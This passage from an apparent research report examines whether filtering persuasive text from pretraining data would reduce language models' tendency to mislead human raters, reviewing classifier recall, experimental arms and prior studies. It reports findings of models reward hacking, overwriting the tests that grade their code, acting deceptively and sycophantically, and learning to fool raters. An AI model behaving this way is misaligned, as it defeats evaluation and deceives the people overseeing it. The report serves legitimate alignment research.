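Hu and colleagues' experiment on reward hacking also added text, but it affected what models tended to do. The researchers trained models on two sets of invented documents that made opposing claims about Claude. Both sets used the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, so a difference between the resulting models should reflect the claims rather than the topic. The researchers then gave the models tasks with a built-in temptation. One task asked for a highly persuasive review of a phone, and a classifier checked whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems.

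Claude Haiku showed much the same pattern as the largest model in the main series. Its rate of reward hacking went from 4.1% to 7.2% or 2.9%, depending on which set of documents it was trained on. Of the other models, one showed no increase and another showed no decrease. After light further training that rewarded only the format of answers, Haiku models trained on documents saying that Claude reward hacks were also more deceptive and agreed more with users' politics. They tried to overwrite the tests that graded their code in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for models trained on neither set.

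More realistic later training removed nearly all of the increase in deception and test-overwriting, but small increases in reward hacking remained, some of which may be noise. Differences in political sycophancy persisted through most versions of the later training but disappeared after supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's production data. The effects generally persisted more through reinforcement learning than through supervised fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues think this is because supervised fine-tuning trains the model on answers from elsewhere, while reinforcement learning works on answers the model samples itself. The corpus account relies on the same mechanism.

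But a smaller experiment in the same study supports the reward account. The researchers took models that reasoned very little about reward after fine-tuning, and trained them in a simple environment where the grader accepted reward hacks as well as proper solutions. All of them hacked more afterwards, including those that had not been trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude. The models that had been trained on those documents reasoned about reward much more often.

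### Ability or inclination?

The three studies suggest that training text can change both how well a model does something and how often it does it, but none of them measured both in the same model. Dalmiere and colleagues assigned every model to write arguments, so they could detect only a change in how well the arguments worked. The reward-hacking documents and the AI filter changed how often models did or chose something, probably without making them any better at it. The only change in ability that Hu and colleagues report is a general decline, with models writing somewhat less correct code after training on either set of documents.

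The distinction matters because inclinations learned from documents seem fragile. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents about how they should behave. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested how robust such an effect is, using an invented trading company whose dispatcher must choose a ship's crew by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. A model was trained on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones that favoured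 profit, the figure dropped to 13%. In conversation, this second model could still recall the charter and still stated a preference for following rules over making money.

Feedback training with a flawed reward constantly supplies conflicting examples of this kind, because each misleading answer that scores well trains the model against whatever restraint it began with. If a persuasion filter only made a model less inclined to manipulate, feedback training would probably undo the effect. A loss of ability might last longer, because the model would have to rediscover techniques before it could use them, but it would soon rediscover the simple tactics that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters.

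### Why removing text is not adding it in reverse

Even if persuasive text had clearly caused the whole d = 0.30, taking such text out of a corpus needn't make a model less persuasive by a similar amount. One reason is that learning usually has diminishing returns. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a skill grows with the amount $n$ of relevant text according to

$$s(n)=\frac{n}{n+k},$$

where $k$ is the amount that produces half of the maximum skill. A corpus with 100 times that amount gives a skill of 0.99. A filter that removes 90% of it still leaves 0.91, and only one that removes 99% brings the skill down to 0.5. Nobody knows the real curve for persuasion, but advertising, argument and flattery are so common on the web that the flat part seems a reasonable guess.

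The effect also depends on when the text is added and how concentrated it is. Tice and colleagues reduced misaligned choices to 9% by spreading about 5.5 billion tokens of good examples through pretraining and midtraining. Concentrating 500 million tokens of them in a final billion tokens of training reduced misaligned choices to 1%, although the model with the spread-out examples did slightly better after later training. Dalmiere and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also added their text late and in bulk. Persuasion text is scattered throughout an ordinary corpus, so removing it isn't the opposite of adding a concentrated dose late in training.

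Removing text can also have a larger effect than adding it. Adding examples of AI behaving badly raised misaligned choices by 6 points on the main questions and had almost no effect on the held-out ones, while the filter lowered them by 14 and 18 points respectively. Perhaps the web already contained so many such examples that adding more changed little. The filter also removed a lot of neutral writing about machine learning, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, if training a finished model on persuasion text had no effect, that wouldn't prove a filter useless.

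Later training can reverse the direction of an effect. After it, the model trained on bad examples throughout pretraining chose misaligned actions less often than the unfiltered model, at 27% against 35% without a system prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. When they added the bad examples only at the end, the figure after later training was about 45%. The OpenAI researchers similarly hypothesise about their own results that documents on either side of the question make alignment failures more salient to the model, which then learns good conduct more efficiently. If persuasion text works like this, filtering it out could make it harder to train a model not to manipulate.

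The kind of text removed also matters. Baines and colleagues' charter documents included two rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. Training on the documents raised one model's compliance with those rules from 19% to 53%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents that showed dispatchers obeying the two rules with the same amount of description. By analogy, a filter that caught handbooks on influence but missed fundraising letters and scam emails might leave in the material that affects the model more.

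Pretraining filters don't cover supervised fine-tuning data, which may also contribute to sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used three tests to measure sycophancy at each stage of training in three openly documented models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. When the researchers scored the training data for how strongly it activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy, the highest-scoring datasets were all fine-tuning sets. They removed no data, so the link is only a correlation. If it is causal, a developer could filter the pretraining corpus thoroughly and still reintroduce much of the sycophancy during fine-tuning.

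Removing a behaviour from a finished model takes much less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but the removal is often superficial. This makes the resulting model an unreliable stand-in for a filtered one. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026), one method cut the rate of flagged deceptive behaviour in a reasoning model from 71% to 3%, but ten steps of further training on examples of the behaviour brought it back to between 59% and 75%. Feedback training involves far more than ten steps, so an experimenter who used such a model could easily mistake relearning for a failure of filtering. Anthropic cites the difficulty of removing knowledge afterwards as its reason for filtering harmful technical information before pretraining, and a fair test of a persuasion filter also has to filter before pretraining.

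## Can a classifier find the persuasion text in a training corpus?

Researchers have filtered pretraining data for medicine and for biology relevant to weapons, and their classifiers found enough of the text to change the models' knowledge of those subjects. Persuasion is harder to find because it has no vocabulary of its own. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the persuasive text in a web-scale corpus a classifier can catch. Without that figure, if a filtered model misled raters as often as an unfiltered one, an experimenter couldn't tell whether the hypothesis was wrong or the filter had missed too much of the text.

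### Where persuasion begins and ends

Persuasion is harder to identify by vocabulary than virology, because a virology paper contains words such as "phlebovirus" that rarely appear elsewhere, while a sales letter consists mostly of ordinary words. Persuasion also appears in many kinds of text, including manuals, adverts, sermons, novels, product reviews and everyday arguments. It is especially common in politics. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) labels parliamentary debates in Bulgarian and Polish and Telegram posts in Russian for 25 techniques, including slogans, loaded language and appeals to values. At least one technique appeared in 50% of the Bulgarian sentences, 46% of the Polish and 59% of the Russian. These texts were chosen for their heated topics, so the share would be lower in ordinary web pages. A filter that removed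 every sentence containing a technique would delete about half of the parliamentary debates in the corpus.

A filter needs a narrower target than "persuasive text". One possible scheme labels text as instruction, use or discussion. Instruction teaches the reader how to influence people, as a sales handbook does. Use is an attempt to influence someone, as in a fundraising letter. Discussion describes or criticises influence without teaching or attempting it, as in a psychology paper or a report of a fraud trial. Annotators would also record whether the influence is manipulative in Jones and Bergen's sense, meaning that it covertly exploits a weakness in how people decide. The main filter could then remove manipulative instruction and use but keep open argument. An experimenter could also remove discussion from the training data of a separate model to see whether it matters.

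Many documents would still be hard to place:

| Text | Likely label | Why annotators might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| A consumer-protection page that quotes a phone scammer's script | Discussion | The quoted script is also a complete example of use |
| A negotiation textbook | Instruction, not manipulative | One chapter may teach fair first offers and the next false deadlines |
| A novel in which a con man talks a widow out of her savings | Use, manipulative | The reader isn't the target, but a model can copy the dialogue |
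| A hotel page stating that two rooms are left | Use | It is manipulative only if there are more than two rooms |
| A glowing product review | Use | It is manipulative if the seller wrote it |
| A sermon urging forgiveness | Use, not manipulative | It may also play on the congregation's guilt |
| A column that argues for a cycle lane with accident figures | Use, not manipulative | The columnist may have left out figures that point the other way |

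The right label for the hotel page and the review depends on facts that aren't in the text, so no classifier that reads only the text can consistently get such cases right.

Even capable models have difficulty separating discussion from use. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 hateful or false statements along with replies that quoted them to rebut them. GPT-4 misclassified the rebuttal as hateful in 20% of the hate-speech cases and as misinformation in 23% of the misinformation cases. Explaining the distinction in the prompt reduced these errors, and current models probably make fewer of them. A persuasion filter that made the same mistake would delete warnings about scams along with the scams.

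Another way to define persuasion text is to work backwards from the test. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from pretraining data and based its definition of "medical" mostly on the topics in three sets of exam questions. The definition included neurology and virology but excluded psychiatry, public health and pregnancy. For persuasion, the definition would start from the tactics that fooled Wen and colleagues' raters, such as invented statistics and consistent arguments for a wrong answer. But an annotator would have trouble finding text that teaches these tactics specifically, because the tactics look like competent explanation.

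### A blocklist for biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the most fully documented filter, which was designed to produce models that know little about biology with possible uses in weapons. A language model extracted technical terms from about 15,000 papers that experts had marked as relevant and then checked the list, and the researchers dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers. A script then searched the pretraining corpus for documents containing at least two of the remaining 6,178 terms and flagged 8.42% of the documents. In the full version of the pipeline, ModernBERT, a small classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored each flagged document, and the filter removed those above a threshold. The version that used the most computation added 0.83% to the computation needed for training.

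The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist caught. The table compares it with a version that used the classifier only for the last 50 billion of 550 billion training tokens. The models had 6.9 billion parameters. Random guessing scores 25% on each test.

| Filter | Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | Same subject, each answer judged separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
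|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the subject that had been removed, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

On labelled test documents, the blocklist flagged 98% of the targets (its recall), and between 44% and 58% of the documents it flagged were targets (its precision). The recall is weak evidence that the blocklist would find most targets on the web, because the web pages in the test set were ones it had already flagged. The other targets were papers from the collection that had supplied the blocklist's terms, or rewrites of those papers as lectures, articles and exams. If a page elsewhere on the web described weapons-related biology in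 other words, the test wouldn't have counted it as a miss.

O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the filter's accuracy on the real corpus, because labelling enough documents would have taken too much work. When they inspected a few of the removed documents, they found plenty of false alarms, including an article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of Covid and a programmer's question about protecting code from copying. They infer from the drop in test scores that recall was high enough. This is reasonable for biology, because the questions measure the knowledge that the filter was meant to remove. A persuasion study can't infer recall from raters' errors, because the study is meant to test whether removing the text changes those errors.

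O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works better on some targets than others. It worked for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but other researchers who filtered out toxic text got mixed results, perhaps because a model can be toxic without precise knowledge. Persuasion has elements of both, since a script for closing a sale is fairly specific but flattery and a confident tone are not.

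### High accuracy on the wrong documents

Anthropic's filter for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons shows how misleading a classifier's test scores can be. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried six methods, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document broke a set of written rules. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering harmless science questions and harmful weapons questions. They compared the methods by their F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

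$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 0.96, but running it on a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, scored 0.94. The researchers filtered the corpus with this smaller model and pretrained new models on what remained. At one threshold, accuracy on weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed about a third of the model's advantage over chance, with no significant drop on the tests of harmless abilities.

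Chen and colleagues then added the Claude 3.5 Sonnet classifier as a second step. Although it had ranked first on the artificial documents, models trained with the two-step filter did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They think real web documents may differ too much from the ones Claude wrote. The same could easily happen with persuasion. A model asked to write a manipulative letter will probably produce an obvious one, and a classifier that catches it may still miss a real letter by an experienced fundraiser.

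### Removing words instead of documents

Much persuasion appears in documents that are mostly about something else, so deleting whole documents is wasteful. Rathi and Radford had the same problem when filtering medical text. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents in an educational web corpus, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens. A document filter therefore discards a lot of harmless text and still leaves medical passages in the documents it keeps.

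Their alternative was to filter individual tokens. They either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a placeholder. They trained models with 521 million parameters on data filtered at thresholds that removed 3% to 50% of all tokens, then measured how well the models predicted medical and biological papers. When both methods worsened prediction of medical papers equally, token filtering worsened prediction of biological papers less than document filtering did. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

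Rathi and Radford labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated one, so that it would cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels using little compute, and it reached an F1 of 0.89 on web text.

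Token filtering would work well on some persuasion text, such as a report of a fraud trial, where it could remove the swindler's pitch and keep the reporting. But some techniques aren't marked by particular words. The techniques that Piskorski and colleagues' annotators found hardest to recognise include straw men, false equivalence and changes of subject. To spot a straw man, a reader has to remember what the other side actually argued, perhaps several paragraphs earlier. A token filter would probably catch loaded language but miss most of these techniques.

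Labels for persuasion would also contain more mistakes than labels for medicine. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective, though additional errors did less harm once there were many. One way they found to compensate was to lower the classifier's threshold so that it missed very little medical text but removed much more harmless text. With enough pretraining, this still suppressed the models' medical ability and preserved much of their other abilities, but the models got worse at everything to some degree.

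Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents made only slightly worse filters than those trained on labels for tokens. This is encouraging for persuasion, because annotators could label whole passages without deciding exactly which words persuade. In a separate test, a large token classifier trained on a weaker one's output outperformed its teacher, while a document classifier trained this way did worse than its teacher.

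However, a persuasion classifier would systematically miss the subtle examples and find the crude ones, so the filtered corpus would still contain the tactics that raters are least likely to notice. A model may also learn persuasion from text that no annotator would label as persuasion. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that their classifier identifies text containing medical knowledge, which isn't quite the same as text that improves medical ability. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

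### How well do persuasion detectors work?

Published detectors of persuasion techniques are far less accurate than the biology and medicine classifiers. Piskorski and colleagues asked five language models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3 70B, which of six broad strategies each sentence used, without giving them any examples. Their overall F1 scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.40. The models recognised attacks on someone's reputation best, scoring up to 0.56, and never scored above 0.28 on distraction.

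The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model for each language to identify the individual techniques. The scores varied widely:

| Technique | Bulgarian F1 | Polish F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Name-calling | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Loaded language | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| Casting doubt | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Appeal to values | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Straw man | 0.29 | 0.00 |

The Polish model recognised appeals to values fairly well, while the Bulgarian model, which had far fewer examples to learn from, identified none correctly.

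Some of these scores are based on fewer than ten test sentences. The Russian model, which had about a third as much training data, did worse on most techniques.

In one respect, these figures understate what a filter could do. A filter only has to decide whether a passage is a target, not name the technique, and it can accept many false alarms. A classifier with an F1 of 0.40 could have 90% recall if its precision were about 26%. Stronger models than these five are now available, though running one on a whole corpus would be expensive.

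In another respect, the figures overstate precision, because about half the sentences in the test were positive. A detector that catches 90% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of everything else has a precision of 90% if half the documents are targets. If only 2% are targets, its precision falls to about 16%, and most of what it removes is harmless.

Filters also miss persuasion text that is paraphrased or written in another language. A phrase list might include "only two left" but not "I'd hate for you to lose it". O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English text, and suspect that this is why it wrongly removed some translation exercises. An experimenter would need to measure recall separately for each language that makes up a sizeable part of the corpus.

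Different filters also remove different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most developers don't release the code for their filters. They then ran seven filters for harmful or low-quality text on the same web pages. One word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of the mentions of Western men, while a quality filter removed 33% and 45%, respectively. Two laboratories could therefore both report removing persuasion text even if they had removed quite different documents.

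### Counting what the filter missed

Measuring recall is difficult because missed targets are rare. Suppose a corpus has one billion documents and 20 million of them (2%) are targets. A filter with 90% recall finds 18 million targets and misses 2 million. If its precision is 50%, it also removes 18 million harmless documents.

The obvious way to check the filter is to label a random sample of the whole corpus. According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), estimating recall to within five percentage points takes a sample with about 385 targets. At 2% prevalence, people would have to read about 19,000 documents. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, describes a more economical approach, which is to sample the flagged and unflagged documents at different rates. If $F$ is the number of targets that the filter found and $M$ the number it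 missed, then

$$\text{recall}=\frac{F}{F+M},\qquad M\approx N\cdot\frac{k}{n},$$

where $N$ is the number of unflagged documents and $k$ the number of targets in a random sample of $n$ of them. About 1,000 flagged documents are enough to estimate $F$ fairly well, because half of them are targets.

Estimating $M$, the number of missed targets, is harder. The filter leaves 964 million documents unflagged, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 21 missed targets. A count of 21 is consistent with a true average of 13 to 32 per sample, so $M$ could be between 1.3 million and 3.1 million, and recall between roughly 85% and 93%.

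Sampling by classifier score narrows the range for recall. Most missed targets probably scored just below the threshold, so the experimenter divides the unflagged documents into bands by score, samples more heavily from the bands nearest the threshold, and weights each band's result by the band's size. Suppose that the 36 million highest-scoring unflagged documents contain 1.8 million of the missed targets, and the other 928 million contain 200,000. Readers label 4,000 documents from the upper band and 6,000 from the lower. If they find 200 targets in the upper band and one in the lower, recall is between roughly 87% and 92%.

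In a worked example with ten bands, this method cut the spread of recall estimates from 0.034 to 0.014 (*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons*, 2025). *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) explains that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because a person makes the final decision on each sampled document. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) warns that classifier scores are often badly calibrated for rare categories, so the experimenter shouldn't treat them as probabilities instead of reading the sampled documents.

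Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower band, where each target that readers find stands for about 155,000 documents in the corpus. The lower band would also contain the kinds of persuasion that the classifier was never trained to detect, such as dialogue in novels or adverts in a language missing from its training data. Sampling fiction and each major language separately would help find them.

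Readers' mistakes can distort the estimate more than chance does. If readers wrongly label one in 500 harmless documents as manipulative, a sample of 10,000 unflagged documents will contain about 20 false targets as well as the 21 real ones, and estimated recall will drop from 90% to about 82%. Piskorski and colleagues had two trained native speakers annotate each document and a third person check the result. A recall study would need similar care for every target found. If readers still disagreed, the experimenter could calculate recall twice, first counting only the documents that every reader labeled as targets, then counting those that at least one reader did.

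### When no difference means nothing

Suppose that, after feedback training, raters accept as many wrong answers from the filtered model as from the unfiltered one. If the classifier's recall is unknown, this result has at least two possible explanations. Persuasion text may not matter, as the reward account predicts, or the filter may have left enough of it for the model to learn the same tactics. The result fits both, so it can't count against the hypothesis.

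Even 90% recall might not be enough. In the example, missed targets make up about 0.2% of the remaining corpus. That lies between the shares at which reinforcement learning failed (0.1%) and worked (1%) in Zhang, Neubig and Yue's arithmetic experiments. If persuasion had a similar threshold, the classifier would need about 95% recall to reduce the share to 0.1%.

Overall recall can also hide poor recall on one type of text. If 18 million of the 20 million targets are examples of use and 2 million are instruction, a filter could find 97% of the first group and only 25% of the second and still have about 90% recall. A null result would then be weak evidence about the effect of removing sales handbooks, because most of the instruction text would still be in the corpus. The experimenter should therefore report recall for each label.

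A more direct check on the filter is to measure how well the filtered model predicts sales handbooks, fundraising letters and scam emails kept out of training, as Rathi and Radford did with medical papers. If it predicts this persuasion text almost as well as the unfiltered model does, it has probably learned much the same things from the text that remained. If it predicts the text much worse and still misleads raters just as often, that is evidence against the corpus account.

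## How should the filtered and unfiltered models be trained so that they can be compared?

Testing whether removing persuasion text reduces exploitation of raters takes more than two models. The simplest experiment would pretrain one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, give both the same feedback training, and count the wrong answers that raters accept from each. If raters accepted fewer from the filtered model, the missing persuasion text might be the reason. But the difference could also arise because the filter removes some harmless prose by mistake, because the filtered model writes worse for some unrelated reason, or because two training runs can turn out differently by luck.

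### Four versions of the corpus

In this report, an arm is a group of models trained on the same version of the data. The term comes from medical trials, where an arm is a group of patients who get the same treatment.

The unfiltered model is trained on the full corpus and shows how much feedback training increases exploitation when nothing has been removed. The filtered model is trained on the same corpus without the documents that the classifier flagged. Both should train on the same number of tokens, so the removed documents have to be replaced. O'Brien and colleagues replaced them with documents that their blocklist had flagged but their classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. For persuasion, an experimenter could replace a manipulative sales page with an honest product page.

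In the random-removal arm, the experimenter removes as much text as in the filtered arm, but picks it at random from comparable documents that the classifier labelled harmless. If the filter takes 3% of the corpus, mostly from shops, forums and opinion sites, this arm also loses 3%, from the same kinds of site. This controls for the effect of losing chatty or commercial prose in general. Removing 3% of the whole corpus at random would not, since it would hardly change the mix of text.

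The restored arm trains on filtered text for most of pretraining, then has persuasion text added back near the end. If removing that text is what protects raters, this arm should mislead them about as often as the unfiltered one. If it doesn't, the filtered arm's result may come from a side effect of filtering, such as the replacement documents. Late restoration could plausibly work, because Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their good examples by adding them only in the last 10% of training. However, it is hard to choose how much text to restore. If persuasion text makes up 2% of a 500-billion-token corpus, putting all of it into the last 50 billion tokens would make a fifth of that stage persuasion text. Restoring it at its natural 2% would give the model only a tenth of the persuasion text used in the unfiltered arm. Experimenters with enough compute should try both.

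The experimenter can create the restored arm without giving it its own full pretraining run by taking the filtered model at 90% of its training and finishing it twice, once with persuasion text and once without. Because both versions share the first 90% of training, chance differences from that stage can't explain a gap between them.

The table gives invented rises in the false positive rate, in percentage points, and what each pattern would suggest.

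| Unfiltered | Random removal | Filtered | Restored | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +20 | +12 | +19 | Persuasion text contributes to exploitation |
| +20 | +12 | +12 | +13 | Losing any text of this kind has the same effect |
| +20 | +20 | +12 | +12 | Filtering has a side effect, or the restored dose was too small |
| +20 | +20 | +20 | +20 | Persuasion text makes no difference, if the filtered model really lacked the knowledge |

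### The size of the effect

Raters judge every arm twice, once after supervised fine-tuning and once after feedback training. Let $U$ and $F$ be the false positive rates of the unfiltered and filtered models. The effect of the filter is

$$D=(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})-(F_{\text{after}}-F_{\text{before}}).$$

If the unfiltered model's rate rises from 45% to 65% and the filtered model's rises from 45% to 57%, then $D$ is 20 − 12 = 8 points, and the filter has removed 40% of the rise. The same formula works for the other two arms, with their rates in place of $F$.

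Subtracting the earlier rates matters when the two models start at different rates. Suppose the filtered model's rate goes from 38% to 58%. Raters still accept fewer of its wrong answers at the end than of the unfiltered model's, but $D$ is zero because feedback training raised both rates by 20 points. A developer might still want that filter, so the final gap of 7 points is worth reporting alongside $D$.

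$D$ is hard to interpret when the two models start from very different acceptance rates. A rise from 20% to 36% is 4 points smaller than a rise from 45% to 65%, but both multiply the odds of acceptance by about 2.3. In the idealised model of feedback training described earlier, two models with these rises would have been under equal pressure. If the starting rates differ by more than a few points, the experimenter should report the change in odds as well as $D$.

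Feedback training has to be identical in every arm, including the questions, the number of updates and the strength of optimisation. All the arms should also share one reward model. Developers often build the reward model from the same pretrained network as the chatbot, and if each arm had its own reward model built this way, the filter would change the reward as well as the model being trained.

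The faults that Chandna and colleagues found in the reading experiment also suggest checks. The fine-tuned model released with the original code chose answer B 88.5% of the time before any feedback training, so the filtered and unfiltered models need to be tested for similar biases before their own feedback training. In the programming task, a limit of 384 tokens per answer may have led the model to write dense code that raters found hard to read. The context window also has to hold the whole passage. Tice and colleagues' models could process only 2,048 tokens at once until midtraining extended this to 16,384, so an experimenter who skipped that stage to save money would again cut the 5,000-token passages short.

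### When the filtered model is just a worse writer

Wen and colleagues' raters caught many of the model's wrong answers before it had feedback training, because its arguments for those answers contradicted themselves. A filtered model that argued this incoherently would mislead few people, regardless of how much persuasion knowledge it had.

The filtered model could also end up with better general ability than the unfiltered one. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), models trained without biology articles predicted other Wikipedia topics slightly better than an unfiltered model did, because more of the same computing budget went to those topics. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared training on web text before and after standard quality filtering. Small models did better with the filtered text, but the unfiltered text gave better results once both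 the model and the training run were large enough. Whether the filtered or unfiltered model writes better may therefore depend on the scale of the experiment.

The easiest check is to have raters judge correct answers too. If they accept 8 points fewer of the filtered model's wrong answers and 8 points fewer of its right ones, the model has probably become less convincing in general. For another check, Shilov and colleagues compared their model with an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) of a filtered model that predicted ordinary text equally well. A persuasion study could do the same by taking an earlier checkpoint of whichever model writes better and giving it the same later training as the other. If the unfiltered model writes better, its earlier checkpoint was also trained on less persuasion text, so the comparison would slightly understate the filter's effect.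 No check can completely separate writing quality from persuasiveness, because a consistent argument is both better written and more persuasive.

### Wrong answers to different questions

The false positive rate covers only wrong answers, and models differ in which questions they get wrong. Chandna and colleagues' repaired model got 51% of questions wrong before feedback training and 28% after. Suppose, for simplicity, that it learned to answer 23 easier questions in every 100 and kept failing on the 28 hardest. Suppose also that, both before and after training, raters accept 30% of wrong answers to the easier questions and 60% of wrong answers to the hard ones. The false positive rate then rises from 46% to 60% even though no answer has become more convincing. The number of wrong answers that raters accept, per 100 questions, falls from about 24 to 17.

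Wen and colleagues avoided this by counting only the questions that their model got wrong before and after training. With two arms, four models would have to fail on the same question, and with four arms, eight would. Few questions would remain, and they would be the hardest. A better approach is to use every verdict on a wrong answer and fit a statistical model that estimates how likely raters are to accept a wrong answer to each question. The experimenter should also report the share of all questions on which raters accept a wrong answer, which doesn't depend on selecting questions that the models got wrong.

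Telling every model which wrong answer to defend is useful as a second measure of efficacy, but it shouldn't replace the main one. It is simpler, and all the arms would argue for the same false claims. However, it measures how well a model misleads on request, which may differ from how a model misleads after feedback training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but was little better than guessing on their own feedback-trained model.

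### Persuasion text in the later data

A pretraining filter doesn't remove persuasion text from instruction data, which includes requests for sales emails and fundraising appeals, along with model answers to them. Tice and colleagues used about four billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, so even if only a tiny share were persuasion text, the model would train on a lot of it.

Huang and Cai (2026) show in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* that later training data can abruptly change how a model responds to people. They followed 30 models through 741 checkpoints. In one trial, a user describes putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and the assistant's reply, written by the researchers, says this was wrong. The researchers then measured how much more often the model dropped that verdict when the user called the act acceptable than when the user made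 a neutral remark. For OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, when data containing instructions entered the mix. For Apertus 8B, it stayed low through pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at supervised fine-tuning. These trials tested whether models give in to users, which is different from misleading raters, though both depend on how the model responds to people.

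The experimenter should therefore run the persuasion filter over the midtraining, fine-tuning and preference data too. Every arm should get the same filtered fine-tuning and preference data, so that the later training stays identical. A second comparison with ordinary fine-tuning data would show whether the benefit remains after the training that developers normally use.

Huang and Cai also found that models built from the same pretrained network give in to pressure on different questions if their later training differs. They predicted which questions would sway the finished Tülu-3 8B. Predictions based on a checkpoint from late in its own training removed 85% of the error that remained after accounting for its answers without pressure, while predictions based on a differently trained model from the same base removed 19%. A published chatbot is therefore a poor substitute for the unfiltered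 model, even if its pretraining data were nearly the same.

### How much could be luck?

Two models trained on identical data differ because they start from different random numbers and read the documents in a different order. Feedback training adds more chance variation. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, some models ended up choosing A almost every time and others ended up choosing B. Hiring more raters makes the measurement of each model more precise but doesn't reduce the variation between models.

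If the rise in the false positive rate varies by $\sigma$ points between repeat runs of one arm, and each arm has $k$ independent runs, the standard error of $D$ from this source alone is

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}.$$

Nobody has published a value of $\sigma$ for this measure. If it were 4 points, one run per arm would give a standard error of 5.7, and an 8-point effect could easily be due to chance. Four runs per arm would reduce the standard error to 2.8.

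*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a modest version of this precaution. For each version of a web corpus, the researchers trained two 1.71-billion-parameter models, each with a different random start and a different sample of the data, and averaged their scores. Repeating the pretraining of a 6.9-billion-parameter model is much less practical, because each run takes about 20,000 GPU-hours. The experimenter could instead pretrain many small models to estimate $\sigma$, and repeat only the feedback training for the large ones. Those repeats wouldn't measure how much the large models vary between pretraining runs, so a single large pretraining run per arm remains weak evidence unless the effect is well outside the range seen in the small models.

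### Checking that the knowledge is gone

To help establish whether the filtered model lacked persuasion knowledge, the experimenter should run three checks on copies of it from before and after feedback training.

One check on the filtering is the model's loss on persuasion text kept out of training, which measures how badly the model predicts that text. Filtering should raise this loss much more than the loss on neighbouring text, such as honest product descriptions, or on unrelated text, such as physics papers. Rathi and Radford warn that loss can make a token filter look more effective than it is, because the filter directly prevents the model from being trained to predict the words on which it is tested. Average loss can also mislead if a few words that the model predicts very badly account for most of the rise. Shilov and colleagues looked at the loss on individual tokens to rule this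 out.

Questions about techniques test knowledge more directly. A question might describe a salesman who asks for a large favour, is refused, and then asks for the small favour he wanted all along, and ask why the second request now tends to succeed. The wrong options need to be written carefully, because models are good at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scored 46% on a standard biology test where chance is 25%, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. Small models may score near chance even when they have the knowledge. For these models, *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured the probability the model assigned to the text of the correct answer, which detects smaller differences than right-or-wrong scoring.

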